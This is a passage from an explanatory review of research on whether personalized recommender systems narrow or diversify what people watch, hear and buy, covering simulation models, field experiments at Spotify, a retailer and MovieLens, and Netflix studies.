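| Expected number of films she would like tonight | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chance that she would like at least one | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The viewer will watch only one film, so she needs a list that is likely to include at least one she likes. The mixed list is better on that measure, even though the two comedies score higher when we count good items. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and diversity can come from scoring a list as if people consumed all of it.

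This list is varied because the service is unsure of her mood. If it knew that she wanted a comedy, two comedies would give her a 75 percent chance of a good film, compared with 50 percent for the mixed list. Perfect prediction would therefore make each night's list narrower. Her viewing over a year could still be 60 percent comedies and 40 percent thrillers, since the service would offer thrillers on the nights she wanted them. Measuring the variety of single lists could therefore suggest that her viewing had narrowed when it had not.

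### When exposure changes taste

All the models so far assume that taste doesn't change. Accurate recommendation looks more dangerous if people come to like what they are shown, because a system that predicts taste correctly also influences it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated one user and 100 items in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. The system shows five items at a time, and the user is more likely to click on items that interest them. In the basic case, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it a little, and not clicking lowers it. The researchers call the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started, with some items becoming irresistible or repellent.

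One system in the model, the oracle, reads the user's current interests without error and always shows the five items that interest the user most. Interests degenerated faster under the oracle than under two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. They degenerated even faster under a system that picked the items whose appeal would change fastest, and slowest when the system showed items at random. So in this model, accuracy itself speeds up the narrowing.

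Adding small random errors to the oracle's scores made interests run away faster, because the errors led it to recommend items with more addictive potential than those it had first ranked highest. Larger errors slowed the process. When new items joined the catalogue at a constant rate, interests stopped running away under both learning algorithms, but not under the oracle.

The appendix to the paper contains a simpler version that makes the key assumption easy to see. If a person repeatedly sees the same item, interest μ changes by

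μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where k is the strength of reinforcement and b is a constant drift. If k is positive, interest generally grows exponentially in one direction or the other. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, for example, a person who starts at 3 falls to 1.7 after ten exposures and ends up at 1. The frightening result therefore depends on liking that keeps feeding on itself. To test it, one could show people the same kind of item many times and see whether their liking keeps climbing or levels off. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly, so such a test needs a good proxy.

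They also treat items as independent, so a growing interest in jazz does nothing to a person's interest in soul. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop this assumption. They represent a person's taste by a vector p and an item by a vector q, both of length 1. The person's liking for the item is p·q, calculated in the same way as a matrix factorization score. After the person consumes the item, taste moves to

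p + η(p·q)q

and the model then rescales the result to length 1. The number η sets how strongly a single item affects taste. If the person likes the item, p·q is positive and taste moves toward it. If the person dislikes the item, taste moves away.

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for jazz and the second for metal. A person with taste (0.8, 0.6) likes both but prefers jazz. The system shows a pure jazz record, q = (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The person's liking for it is 0.8, so taste moves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 toward jazz, to (1.2, 0.6). Dividing by that vector's length, 1.34, gives (0.89, 0.45). A second jazz record moves taste to (0.95, 0.32). The ratio of metal to jazz falls by a third each time, from 0.75 to 0.50 to 0.33, and after ten records it is about 0.01.

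Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a person likes an item even slightly at the start, showing it repeatedly always makes their taste converge on it. They call pleasing people "almost trivial" in this case, because a system can pick nearly anything the person mildly likes and keep showing it until they love it. High engagement would then be poor evidence that the system had found the right item in the first place.

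The tastes of similar people can converge on the same item and lose their differences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. How much this happens depends on the catalogue. An item that exactly matched a person's taste wouldn't change it, but a shared catalogue may not contain such an item.

They also find that alternating at random among items on different sides of a person's taste keeps it nearly still. If one record leans toward jazz and another leans equally far toward metal, the pulls cancel on average. The proof requires a varied enough catalogue and assumes that people become less impressionable over time. If they don't, taste keeps wobbling with each new item.

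Jazz records reduce the taste for metal only because the model rescales taste to length 1. Before rescaling, the vector in the example was (1.2, 0.6), so the liking for metal was still 0.6. Rescaling doesn't change how items are ranked, because ranking depends only on the relative size of the numbers. But it matters a lot for the claim that someone's taste has narrowed, because a person who still loves metal but now loves jazz more hasn't lost anything, unlike a person who no longer enjoys metal. A test would have to measure liking for the genre that the system stopped showing, ideally on an absolute scale and in a setting where the system doesn't choose the music.

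*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models two other psychological accounts of how taste changes. Under mere exposure, people like things more because they have encountered them before, and engagement rises most when the recommender sticks closely to its top picks. Under surprise, people come to like an item more only when it is better than they expected. This effect fades as their expectations catch up, and a disappointing experience can then make them like the item less. The accounts differ on whether repetition keeps strengthening taste, so it would help to record what people expected from an item as well as how they responded to it.

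### Familiarity and boredom

In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Cultural Economics, the economist and novelist Samsun Knight assumes that enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls as boredom sets in, as it does for anyone who has heard a favourite song too many times. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight starts from what the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy called consumption capital, the idea that past exposure to a good raises future enjoyment of it. In their account, more familiarity is always better.

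In this model, a platform that maximizes engagement can go wrong by looking only a short way ahead, even if it understands how familiarity works. Platforms generally test changes over weeks or months, while Knight thinks tastes evolve over years or decades.

Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 5 units of enjoyment every month, while an unfamiliar one gives 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second, and so on up to 8, where it stays. After three months the unfamiliar style has produced 6 units and the familiar one 15, so a platform that compares them over a quarter rejects the unfamiliar style. But the unfamiliar style's total overtakes in the tenth month, and after a year it leads by 68 to 60. A platform could therefore forecast each next month's enjoyment perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

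The other mistake is to treat taste as fixed. Engagement then looks like a sign of quality, even though it partly reflects how often the platform has already shown the style. According to Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, Knight proves that such a curator eventually stops exploring. It can also end up straddling, Knight's term for alternating between a good item it has overplayed and a poor one it shows just often enough to confirm that it's poor.

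Suppose a listener rates soul at 9 after a break from it and 5 when she is sick of it, and always rates country at 4. The platform plays soul nearly all the time, so it records soul as a 5. It tries country now and then and records it as a 4. All its predictions come true, so the platform has no evidence of a problem. But if a month's break restores her enjoyment of soul, alternating the two genres month by month would give her an average of 6.5. Knight calls the platform's situation a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are accurate only as long as the platform keeps behaving as it does.

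A less accurate recommender can therefore serve people better. In Knight's model, listeners' long-run welfare first rises and then falls as prediction noise increases. With moderate noise, the platform plays overplayed favourites less often and unfamiliar styles often enough for people to start liking them. Too much noise wastes what the platform knows about its listeners. Dolan reports that Knight checked the proofs with 1,000 simulation trials, and that the benefit of noise was clearer with three or more items, because without noise a new item that people would come to love could stay undiscovered. Knight adds that large catalogues make the problem worse, since a platform can rotate through a small familiar set and leave good unfamiliar items unplayed.

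Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise did harm. In their basic case, users never tire of anything, so a random error mostly helps the system find something more addictive. Knight's listeners do get tired of things, so an error gives them a break. Whether imprecision helps depends on how boredom works, which is an empirical question.

Knight's result is also narrower than the article's title suggests, because it applies to platforms that are short-sighted or misunderstand taste. A platform that correctly modelled how familiarity builds and fades, and planned over decades, could schedule the rests and introductions itself, without random errors. Knight therefore recommends longer evaluation periods and explicit models of familiarity, as well as extra exploration. If "perfect" includes predicting what people would come to love, the model provides no argument against perfect recommendation.

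The main historical example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. Knight argues that an algorithm in control of all music discovery in 1978 would have recommended it to fans of disco and funk, detected low engagement and stopped recommending it. That is plausible for a system that judges a song by listeners' average response. A personalized system might have done better, since it could have kept playing hip-hop to the minority who liked it at once. Hip-hop also spread through parties and records during the years when radio stations largely avoided it, so Knight's argument only works if the algorithm controls nearly everything people hear.

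No listeners took part in the study. Dolan mentions possible tests, such as comparing how quickly people tire of a genre under highly personalized and human-curated recommendations, or checking streaming records for faster burnout after platforms introduced precise targeting. A more direct test would be to leave a style out of some recommendations for a few months for people who have heard a lot of it, and see whether their enjoyment recovers. To test the other half of the curve, a platform would have to keep playing an unfamiliar style to a random group for much longer than the usual trial, even while engagement was low.

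Enjoyment may also peak at a particular degree of novelty. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), curiosity about a recommendation is highest at an intermediate gap and fades as the gap grows. The peak shifts with experience, so people whose recent choices involved larger gaps are most curious at larger gaps. If that is right, a long run of safe recommendations would leave a person less curious about distant ones, and a system that measured their curiosity would correctly infer that they prefer safe recommendations. But this shift is an axiom of the theory, so it needs separate evidence.

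Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, treat musical taste as learned from each encounter, as people balance the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. In their simulation, algorithmic curation reduces the diversity of consumption only beyond a sharp threshold, and listeners with more cultural capital are better protected. A threshold would make experiments hard to interpret, because a platform that compared two mild levels of curation could find no effect even if stronger curation would have a large one. Comparing several levels would be more informative.

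They also argue that economists cannot judge a cultural market by what people choose in it, because preferences adapt to what the market offers. This objection applies to much of the evidence that platforms use. Someone who has learned to like a narrow feed will click on it, rate it highly and perhaps sincerely defend it. To judge whether the narrow feed was worse for them, one would have to compare them with similar people who had a broader feed, and even then somebody would have to decide whose enjoyment counts for more.

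### Why platforms might be short-sighted

Knight takes short evaluation periods as given. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, offer an economic reason for them. They compare a myopic recommender, which picks the best item for the next moment, with a forward-looking one, which will make a worse recommendation now to learn more about the user. When a single firm serves the user, the forward-looking recommender shows more niche content than the myopic one and earns lower profits at first but higher profits later.

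Competition weakens this incentive. If a user can open a rival's app after a bad recommendation, the firm can experiment less and shows less niche content. The user's patience then matters more than the firm's. As users become less patient, the best forward-looking recommender behaves more like the myopic one, and the two are identical when users are completely impatient.

Longer horizons don't always help users, however. Cao and colleagues find that with a single firm and sufficiently impatient users, the forward-looking recommender makes users worse off because it customizes too much. Under competition it always makes them better off, but firms have less reason to build it. Tastes are fixed in this model, so the firm experiments only to discover what a person already likes. Even a very patient firm would stop playing hip-hop to a disco fan once it was sure the fan disliked it. It would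 continue only if it expected the fan's taste to change.

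## What happens when personalized recommendations replace non-personalized ones?

Theorists have to assume what people would choose without a personalized recommender, but a platform can find out with an experiment that randomly assigns users to personalized recommendations or an alternative. If the groups are large, a sizeable difference between them almost certainly comes from the recommendations. But the result also depends on what the comparison group sees, which may be a list of hits or no recommendations. The two largest experiments on variety used different comparison groups and got opposite results.

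### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues analysed a test that Spotify ran from April 18 to May 2, 2019. It included 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All of them saw a row of ten podcasts, called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home page. For about half, a neural network picked the podcasts from their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their gender, age group and country. This list was slightly personalized too, but a 27-year-old Danish woman who loved metal got the same ten podcasts as one who loved opera.

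More people listened to podcasts when they got personalized lists. About 6.5 percent of them played a podcast during the two weeks, versus 4.8 percent of the comparison group, and streams per person were 28.90 percent higher. Holtz and colleagues estimate that all of this growth came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, and that those who would have listened anyway had slightly fewer streams.

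Among people who listened, average entropy over the thirteen podcast categories was 11.51 percent lower with personalized lists (0.549 instead of 0.620). This corresponds to a fall in the effective number of categories from about 1.86 to 1.73, or 7 percent.

Because the lists also influenced who listened, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either list, and found that the variety of their listening fell by 11.29 percent. They used age, gender and account age to estimate who these people were. The result is right only if, among people who match on those three traits, those who would have listened with either list would have chosen as varied a mix as those who would have listened with only one.

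A bigger weakness is that people listened to very little, averaging about 1.6 streams per listener in the comparison group and 1.5 in the personalized group. Someone who plays one podcast has an entropy of 0 if it has a single category tag, but 1.39 if it is tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories. That is the same entropy as someone who splits their listening evenly among four podcasts from different categories. Much of the measured variety therefore comes from tags, and the personalized lists may simply have contained podcasts with fewer tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much this contributed, though they think it reasonable to count a podcast with fewer tags as less diverse. The experiment also measured people's first tries at a new medium, which may differ a lot from what they would listen to after a year.

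Listeners also became less alike. The paper's main measure of aggregate diversity, or how much listeners differ from one another, rose by 5.96 percent, from 0.710 to 0.753. It takes the cosine similarity between each listener's mix of categories and the group's average mix, subtracts it from 1, squares the result and averages over all listeners. The group's streams also became more evenly spread, as the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Together with the narrower individual listening, this is the pattern Pariser feared, although the changes were modest.

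### The rest of the app and the following weeks

The test changed only the home page, but people with personalized lists also listened more elsewhere in the app. They streamed 55.75 percent more from the home page and 10.47 percent more from search, their library and other sections. Among people who used each part of the app, entropy was 17.70 percent lower for streams from the home page and 3.31 percent lower for streams from elsewhere. Listeners differed more from one another in what they streamed from the home page, with no significant change elsewhere.

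Holtz and colleagues take this spillover as a sign that recommendations can affect what people seek out for themselves. A more mundane explanation is that people were returning to podcasts they had found on the home page. Someone who discovers a true crime podcast there and follows it can play the next episode from their library, and Spotify then counts that stream as coming from outside the home page. The row of suggestions also vanished as soon as a person played or followed any podcast, so nobody could use it to get back to what they had found. One could tell the two explanations apart by counting only streams of podcasts that had never appeared in the person's row.

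Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until July 17 and found that the differences in the amount and variety of listening shrank soon after the test ended, in some cases to nothing. That suggests two weeks of personalized suggestions didn't change people's habits much. The later weeks are weak evidence, however, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May. Both groups then saw the same kind of list, so they would probably have become similar anyway.

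### Products on a Canadian shopping site

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses a two-week test from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The test covered 1,138,238 people and 82,290 products, from groceries to films. The retailer randomly assigned a tenth of its visitors to see a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the current item, and another tenth to see products also bought by people who had bought it. The comparison group saw no panel.

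Both panels used collaborative filtering, trained on 60 days of behaviour and updated every three days. The system used each visitor's history, but it showed all new visitors the same suggestions for a given product. Most people visited only once during the test, so the panel was probably not very personalized for many of them.

Purchases were more concentrated in a few product subcategories with either panel than with no panel, as measured by the Gini coefficient. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory took 5.6 percent of purchases instead of 2.2 percent, and the top five took 14.5 percent instead of 10.0 percent. A smaller group tends to look more concentrated because, by chance, it buys nothing from more subcategories. Lee and Hosanagar allowed for this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples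 from the comparison group.

The site grouped films, music and books into one category. Its Gini coefficient was clearly higher with the purchase-based panel (0.902) than without recommendations (0.846). With the view-based panel it was 0.853, which is too close to 0.846 to rule out chance. Among films, action sold best without recommendations and comedy sold best with the purchase-based panel, where comedy's share was 11 percentage points larger than action's had been without recommendations. But only 993 people in the whole test bought anything related to films, and perhaps 120 of them had the purchase-based panel, so comedy's lead could easily be due to chance.

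The panels had no clear effect on how varied each person's purchases were. The average Gini coefficient for individuals was slightly lower with the panels, which would mean more variety, but results for separate product categories went in both directions and most were not significant. These results are weak evidence that individual diversity held steady, because the measure could hardly have detected a change. It counts every subcategory a person did not buy from, and buyers made only two or three purchases on average, so everyone scores about 0.998. The groups differed only in the fifth decimal place.

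The combinations that people bought provide better evidence. Lee and Hosanagar linked two subcategories if any shopper had bought from both. The five best-selling subcategories had an average of 36 links without recommendations and 52 with the purchase-based panel. So people were combining products from more parts of the shop, but the panel was leading many of them to the same parts. For example, if the page for a tent leads a thousand campers to the same lantern, each camper buys from an extra subcategory while sales become more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation had shown that both effects could occur together.

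Sales of less popular products rose, but sales of popular products rose by a larger percentage, so the less popular products lost market share. Whether this harms a maker depends on what the maker needs. A small film distributor with fixed costs gains from selling 110 discs instead of 100, even if a blockbuster's sales go from 10,000 to 13,000. If shops stock only the titles with the largest market share, the same change could hurt the distributor.

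### Recommending from purchases or from views

The purchase-based panel raised the average number of items bought per buyer by 5 percent, from 2.44 to 2.56, and barely affected how many products people viewed. The view-based panel increased product views by 11 percent and had no significant effect on purchases per buyer.

Purchase-based recommendations also made sales more concentrated overall, though not in every category. In sports and recreation, the Gini coefficient was 0.634 with no recommendation panel, 0.732 with the purchase-based panel and 0.786 with the view-based one. Lee and Hosanagar found that most differences between the two panels within individual categories were not significant.

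The overall difference may arise because people tend to view substitutes but buy complements. Someone choosing a tent looks at several tents, then buys one along with a lantern. Lee and Hosanagar add that shoppers may trust what other people bought more than what they viewed, or that purchase data may produce better matches. They couldn't test these ideas because their data didn't include which products the panels had recommended to each person.

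### Collaborative filtering and content filtering

*Economic corollaries of personalized recommendations* (Molaie and Lee, 2022) reports a randomized field experiment on sales that tested two neural recommenders, neural collaborative filtering and deep content filtering. Deep content filtering learns from product features, so in principle it can recommend products that hardly anyone has bought yet.

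In an experiment, Molaie and Lee found that recommenders reduced individual diversity but could either raise or lower aggregate sales diversity. They concluded that the aggregate effect depends on the system's design. If they are right, there is no general answer to whether recommenders concentrate sales, and a result from one algorithm may not apply to another.

They also report that recommenders "amplify homogenization". Where individual diversity fell but aggregate diversity rose, different people's purchases had presumably become less alike, so the homogenization was probably within each person's own purchases.

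### Being shown a film and learning about it

A recommendation might work by reminding people that something exists or by convincing them that they would like it. If reminders are enough, a platform could broaden what people watch by showing them more kinds of film, but if people also need convincing, they may not watch an unfamiliar film however often they see it recommended.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these effects with an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Two of them had also worked on *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, which models people as sticking to what they know. For each user, the team took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. In each set, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one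 to be eligible only for a survey, and one to be a control.

In the survey, users saw a film's title and poster, then reported what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. This made them think about the film without seeing the site's prediction. Recommended films could appear both in the survey and among the "top picks" on the home page. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

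Users watched 1.2 percent of the control films, 1.4 percent of the survey films and 3.2 percent of the recommended ones. This strict measure used dates and earlier answers to check that people had watched a film during the experiment. If every new rating counts as a viewing, the figures are 1.2, 2.3 and 3.6 percent, and mere exposure accounts for nearly half of the total effect rather than a tenth. The strict measure is more convincing because a survey can easily prompt people to rate a film they saw years ago.

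However, recommended films had advantages besides the information users received about their quality. They appeared prominently on the home page, possibly on several visits, with a link to the trailer, cast and synopsis. The survey had no such link. Users opened the details page for 1.2 percent of the control films. Recommendation raised this rate by 4.5 percentage points, while the survey had no effect on it. Some of what Aridor and colleagues call the informational effect may therefore come from repeated exposure and convenience.

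On average, recommendations did not make users more certain about a film or move their expected rating closer to the site's prediction, but they did both when users had been very unsure beforehand. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the paper, adds that the informational effect is particularly strong among less experienced consumers.

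The experiment tested how recommendations work rather than whether they narrow viewing, but it supports part of the hopeful theory. A recommendation can change the beliefs of someone like a jazz fan who doesn't know whether she would enjoy opera. The site would have to recommend opera first, though, and every film in this experiment was already among those it predicted the user would like best.

The results also suggest how narrowing could occur without any change in the algorithm. Watching a film made people more certain about similar films, and people were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. A viewer who accepts one recommended thriller may therefore find the next thriller a safer choice than a musical, even if she liked both equally at first. Recommendations that people didn't act on did not make them more certain about similar films.

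### Switching personalization off

Privacy rules give companies a reason to ask what happens when recommendations don't use personal data. The furniture retailer Wayfair tested this on 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. One group saw products ranked by each person's browsing history, and the other saw a ranking of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalized rankings were 10 percent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same product category.

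The lower rate of returns suggests that personalization helped people find things that suited them better than a bestseller list could. This evidence is useful because it covers two years and reflects what people did after seeing the product at home. The repeat purchases are harder to interpret. A customer who buys a second lamp because she loved the first is satisfied, but a measure based on categories would record her purchases as less varied. Furniture is also a limited guide to music or film, because people buy furniture far less often than they listen to music or watch films.

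### Why the largest results point in opposite directions

| | What the experiment compared | One person's variety | The group's variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Podcasts picked from music history, against hits in the user's demographic group, for two weeks | Lower | Higher |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail goods | Panels based on purchases or views, against no panel, for two weeks | No clear change | Lower |
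| Molaie and Lee, retail sales | Neural collaborative filtering and deep content filtering | Lower | Higher or lower, depending on design |
| Aridor and colleagues, films | Recommended films, films in a survey and films left alone, for about six months | Not tested | Not tested |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they counted categories, while earlier research usually counted sales of individual products. This can't explain the difference in aggregate diversity, because both teams measured it by category and by individual item. On Spotify, streams also became less concentrated across individual podcasts. At the retailer, the increase in concentration was even clearer across individual products than across subcategories. The choice of metric could explain some of the difference in individual diversity, since entropy among listeners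 can change noticeably while a Gini coefficient that counts hundreds of unused subcategories stays almost fixed.

The algorithm is a more plausible cause. The retailer's system learned which products people viewed or bought together and retrained every three days, so early popularity could lead to more recommendations. Spotify's network chose podcasts based on people's music history, and the lists stayed the same throughout the test, so no feedback loop could develop. Molaie and Lee's results also suggest that changing the algorithm alone can reverse the effect on aggregate diversity. Neither large test included a list designed for variety, which might have changed the results again.

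The products differ too. A podcast has many episodes, so a person who finds a good one can listen to nothing else for a month. Someone who has just bought a tent doesn't need another tent but may well need a lantern. Buying both makes her purchases more varied but doesn't show that her tastes have broadened. The Spotify result is therefore more relevant to cultural taste, despite its small number of streams per listener.

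But the comparison group is probably the most important difference. In Spotify's comparison group, everyone of the same age, gender and country saw the same ten hits, which pushes many people towards a few podcasts. Replacing those hits with a different list for each person will almost inevitably spread listening out. The retailer's comparison group had no panel and relied on searching and browsing. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) point out in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* that recommendations can show people products they value highly, make a site easier to navigate and expose them to more product information. A test against no panel measures these effects together, so it can't isolate the effect of personalization.

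The two aggregate results may not conflict. Suppose a platform's Gini coefficient is 0.60 with no recommendations, 0.65 with personalized ones and 0.70 with a list of hits. Replacing the list of hits with personalized recommendations would then reduce concentration, while adding them where there were no recommendations would increase it.

The same could be true for individuals. A list of hits may include comedy, news and true crime, which makes it more varied than a list built around one person's interests. With no list at all, many people may buy only what they came for. Personalized recommendations could then narrow what a person consumes compared with a list of hits, but broaden it compared with no recommendations. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to get personalized recommendations, a list of hits or no recommendations, then using the same measure of how varied each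 user's consumption is.

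## Do better algorithms narrow consumption more?

If accurate prediction narrows what people consume, better prediction should narrow it further. Testing this requires comparing a personalized recommender with a better one, rather than with a list of popular titles or no recommendations at all. Netflix ran this comparison with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that the better system spread viewing over more titles.

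### A frozen recommender and an improving one

One group of subscribers kept the recommender as it stood when the test began. The other group received every improvement Netflix released during the 60 days. These were routine changes, such as adjustments to the model's architecture, new weights on signals like plays and thumbs-up ratings, and separate ranking models for particular parts of the app. None was meant to promote either popular or obscure titles, so any change in concentration was a by-product.

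The paper ranks titles by plays and divides them into "superstars" (the top 5 percent), the "long tail" (the bottom half) and the "middle tail" in between. The improving recommender shifted both recommendations and plays from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail gained almost nothing. Among the superstars, the drop was sharpest for the top 1 percent. The HHI across titles fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. That makes the effective number of titles about 6 percent higher for recommendations and 1.2 percent higher for plays.

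Plays probably changed less than recommendations because people can search for a hit or continue a series whatever the home page suggests. But they didn't avoid the new recommendations. The share of first plays in each session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5 percent. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 percent.

These effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine work, and the gains in viewing held steady or grew over the test. If the HHI for plays fell another 1.2 percent every two months, it would be about 7 percent lower after a year. It may not keep falling at that rate, and the theory below gives a reason why the gains for the middle tail should eventually stop.

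A recommender could also spread viewing by sending people to titles they don't much like. Subscribers with the improving system gave 0.57 percent more thumbs-up ratings, and they started 1.3 percent more titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes that day. But both measures fell slightly as a share of everything they played. This fits the paper's theory, in which better recommendations also lead to some extra viewing that people value less. In both groups, the titles people played later in the test suited them less well than the first ones. After allowing for these extra plays, the researchers couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse than the ones they replaced.

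### Why poor prediction favours hits

The paper explains the shift with what it calls a popularity default. A recommender has to guess how much a particular person will like a title. If it has little reliable information about that person's taste for the title, its best guess is close to what people in general think of it, and hits do well on that standard. In the paper's model, the score of a title is

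s = μ + wη

Here μ is the title's average appeal and η is a noisy estimate of how much more or less this person likes it than the average person does. The weight w determines how far the system trusts that estimate:

w = δλσ² / (1 + δλσ²)

δ is the quality of the algorithm, λ is the amount of data on the title, and σ² measures how much tastes differ between people. The weight is close to 0 for a poor algorithm or an obscure title and approaches 1 as the algorithm becomes perfect.

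Suppose σ² is 1 and an upgrade makes the algorithm four times as good. One viewer's favourite is a moderately popular film and another's is a niche film. Each would get 4 units of enjoyment from their favourite and 3 from the current hit. The algorithm has a tenth as much data on the niche film as on the moderately popular one, and the noisy estimates happen to be correct.

| | Average appeal | Enjoyment for its fan | Weight and score before | Weight and score after |
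|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 3 | 3 | any weight, 3.0 | any weight, 3.0 |
| Moderately popular film | 2 | 4 | 0.33, 2.7 | 0.67, 3.3 |
| Niche film | 1 | 4 | 0.05, 1.1 | 0.17, 1.5 |

Before the upgrade, the system recommends the hit to both viewers. Afterwards, the fan of the moderately popular film gets her favourite, because it now scores higher than the hit for her. The fan of the niche film still gets the hit. The upgrade slightly raises the predicted chance that he would like the niche film, but by far too little to offset its low average appeal.

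The theory therefore predicts that improving a very crude algorithm mostly helps it match people with hits, improving a mature one mostly helps the middle tail, and the long tail gains most only when the algorithm is extremely accurate. With perfect prediction, w is 1 for every title and everyone gets their favourite. That would end popularity bias, but it wouldn't make all titles equally popular. A film that is the favourite of a fifth of viewers would still get a fifth of the recommendations.

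This is the opposite of what we would see if accuracy produced sameness. It agrees with the simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar and by Chaney and colleagues, in which recommenders made people's consumption too similar because they predicted people's preferences poorly. The holdback tested many changes together, so it doesn't prove that the popularity default is the cause. Netflix could test the mechanism directly by hiding part of the data on some randomly chosen titles from a copy of the recommender. If the theory is right, those titles should lose recommendations to hits.

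### What the holdback leaves open

Viewing can become less concentrated across the population without each viewer's range growing. For someone who plays 20 titles in two months, an increase of 1.2 percent is about a quarter of a title, and the extra title could easily be in a genre they already watch. The paper doesn't measure how varied each person's viewing was by genre or any other category.

Better targeting could even have narrowed each viewer's range, for example by replacing the hit costume drama at the top of a crime fan's page with a Danish detective series. In Spotify's podcast experiment and the perfect-information simulation by Anwar and colleagues, each person's range narrowed even as people became less alike. The Netflix results are consistent with people becoming less alike, but they don't test whether each person's range narrowed.

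Both groups also had personalized recommendations throughout, so the test measures the effect of improving personalization and can't show the effect of personalization itself. A 60-day test also can't settle Knight's argument that accurate recommenders serve people badly over years. All six authors worked at Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommendations help a wider range of titles. The large random groups make the main figures credible, but the company chose which outcomes to study and left out an obvious one, the variety of each person's viewing.

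### Going back to older algorithms

Two months is a short time in the development of recommenders. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated the effect of a longer period of development by simulating the replacement of Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. They used a statistical model of what people choose on Netflix, fitted to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million subscribers in the United States, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from.

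Each day, a simulated viewer picks one title or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it matches the viewer's history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, which makes recommendations look more powerful than they are. To account for this, the researchers compared viewers who had similar profiles in the recommender system but got different recommendations, partly because Netflix adds some random variation to learn from.

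They checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million people each, in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the titles they actually switched to. That is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes in recommendations. Replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change, so the figures below are less certain. Engagement here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day.

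| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | HHI | Effective number of titles | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −30% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | −27% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, personalizes recommendations, but in this simulation it concentrates viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits does. This may help explain why the older collaborative filtering that Lee and Hosanagar studied concentrated sales.

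The Gini coefficient hardly changes in any row because it mostly reflects the thousands of titles that few people watch under any recommender. Most of the change is among the hits, so it shows up in the HHI.

Random recommendations spread viewing across titles only slightly more than the current system does, presumably because people ignore most random suggestions and watch the popular titles they already wanted to see. If so, the current recommender produces nearly as much variety as random suggestions could, with much higher engagement.

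The comparison with matrix factorization probably makes the current system look better than it should. The researchers used a plain, untuned version, and they note that it doesn't represent any particular recommender Netflix once ran. A well-tuned version might have concentrated viewing less. The model also leaves out longer-term changes in taste or the catalogue. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

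### Finding fans or creating them

The model also helps with a question that matters for taste, which is how far recommendations change what people watch. When Netflix recommends a title to someone, that person is much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who gets no such recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divided this gap into parts:

- Selection accounts for 51.3 percent. Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway.
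- Exposure accounts for 6.8 percent. This is the boost from recommending the title to an average person.
- Targeting accounts for 41.9 percent. The people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average person would.

Suppose an average subscriber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title without a recommendation. Exposure roughly triples that, adding 2 in 1,000. If those 2 are 6.8 percent of the gap between this subscriber and the people Netflix recommends the title to, selection adds another 15 and targeting another 12, so those people have about a 30 in 1,000 chance of watching. About half of the gap would exist without any recommendation. High click rates are therefore poor evidence that a platform is steering people, even though recommendations do affect what people watch and cause the other half of the gap.

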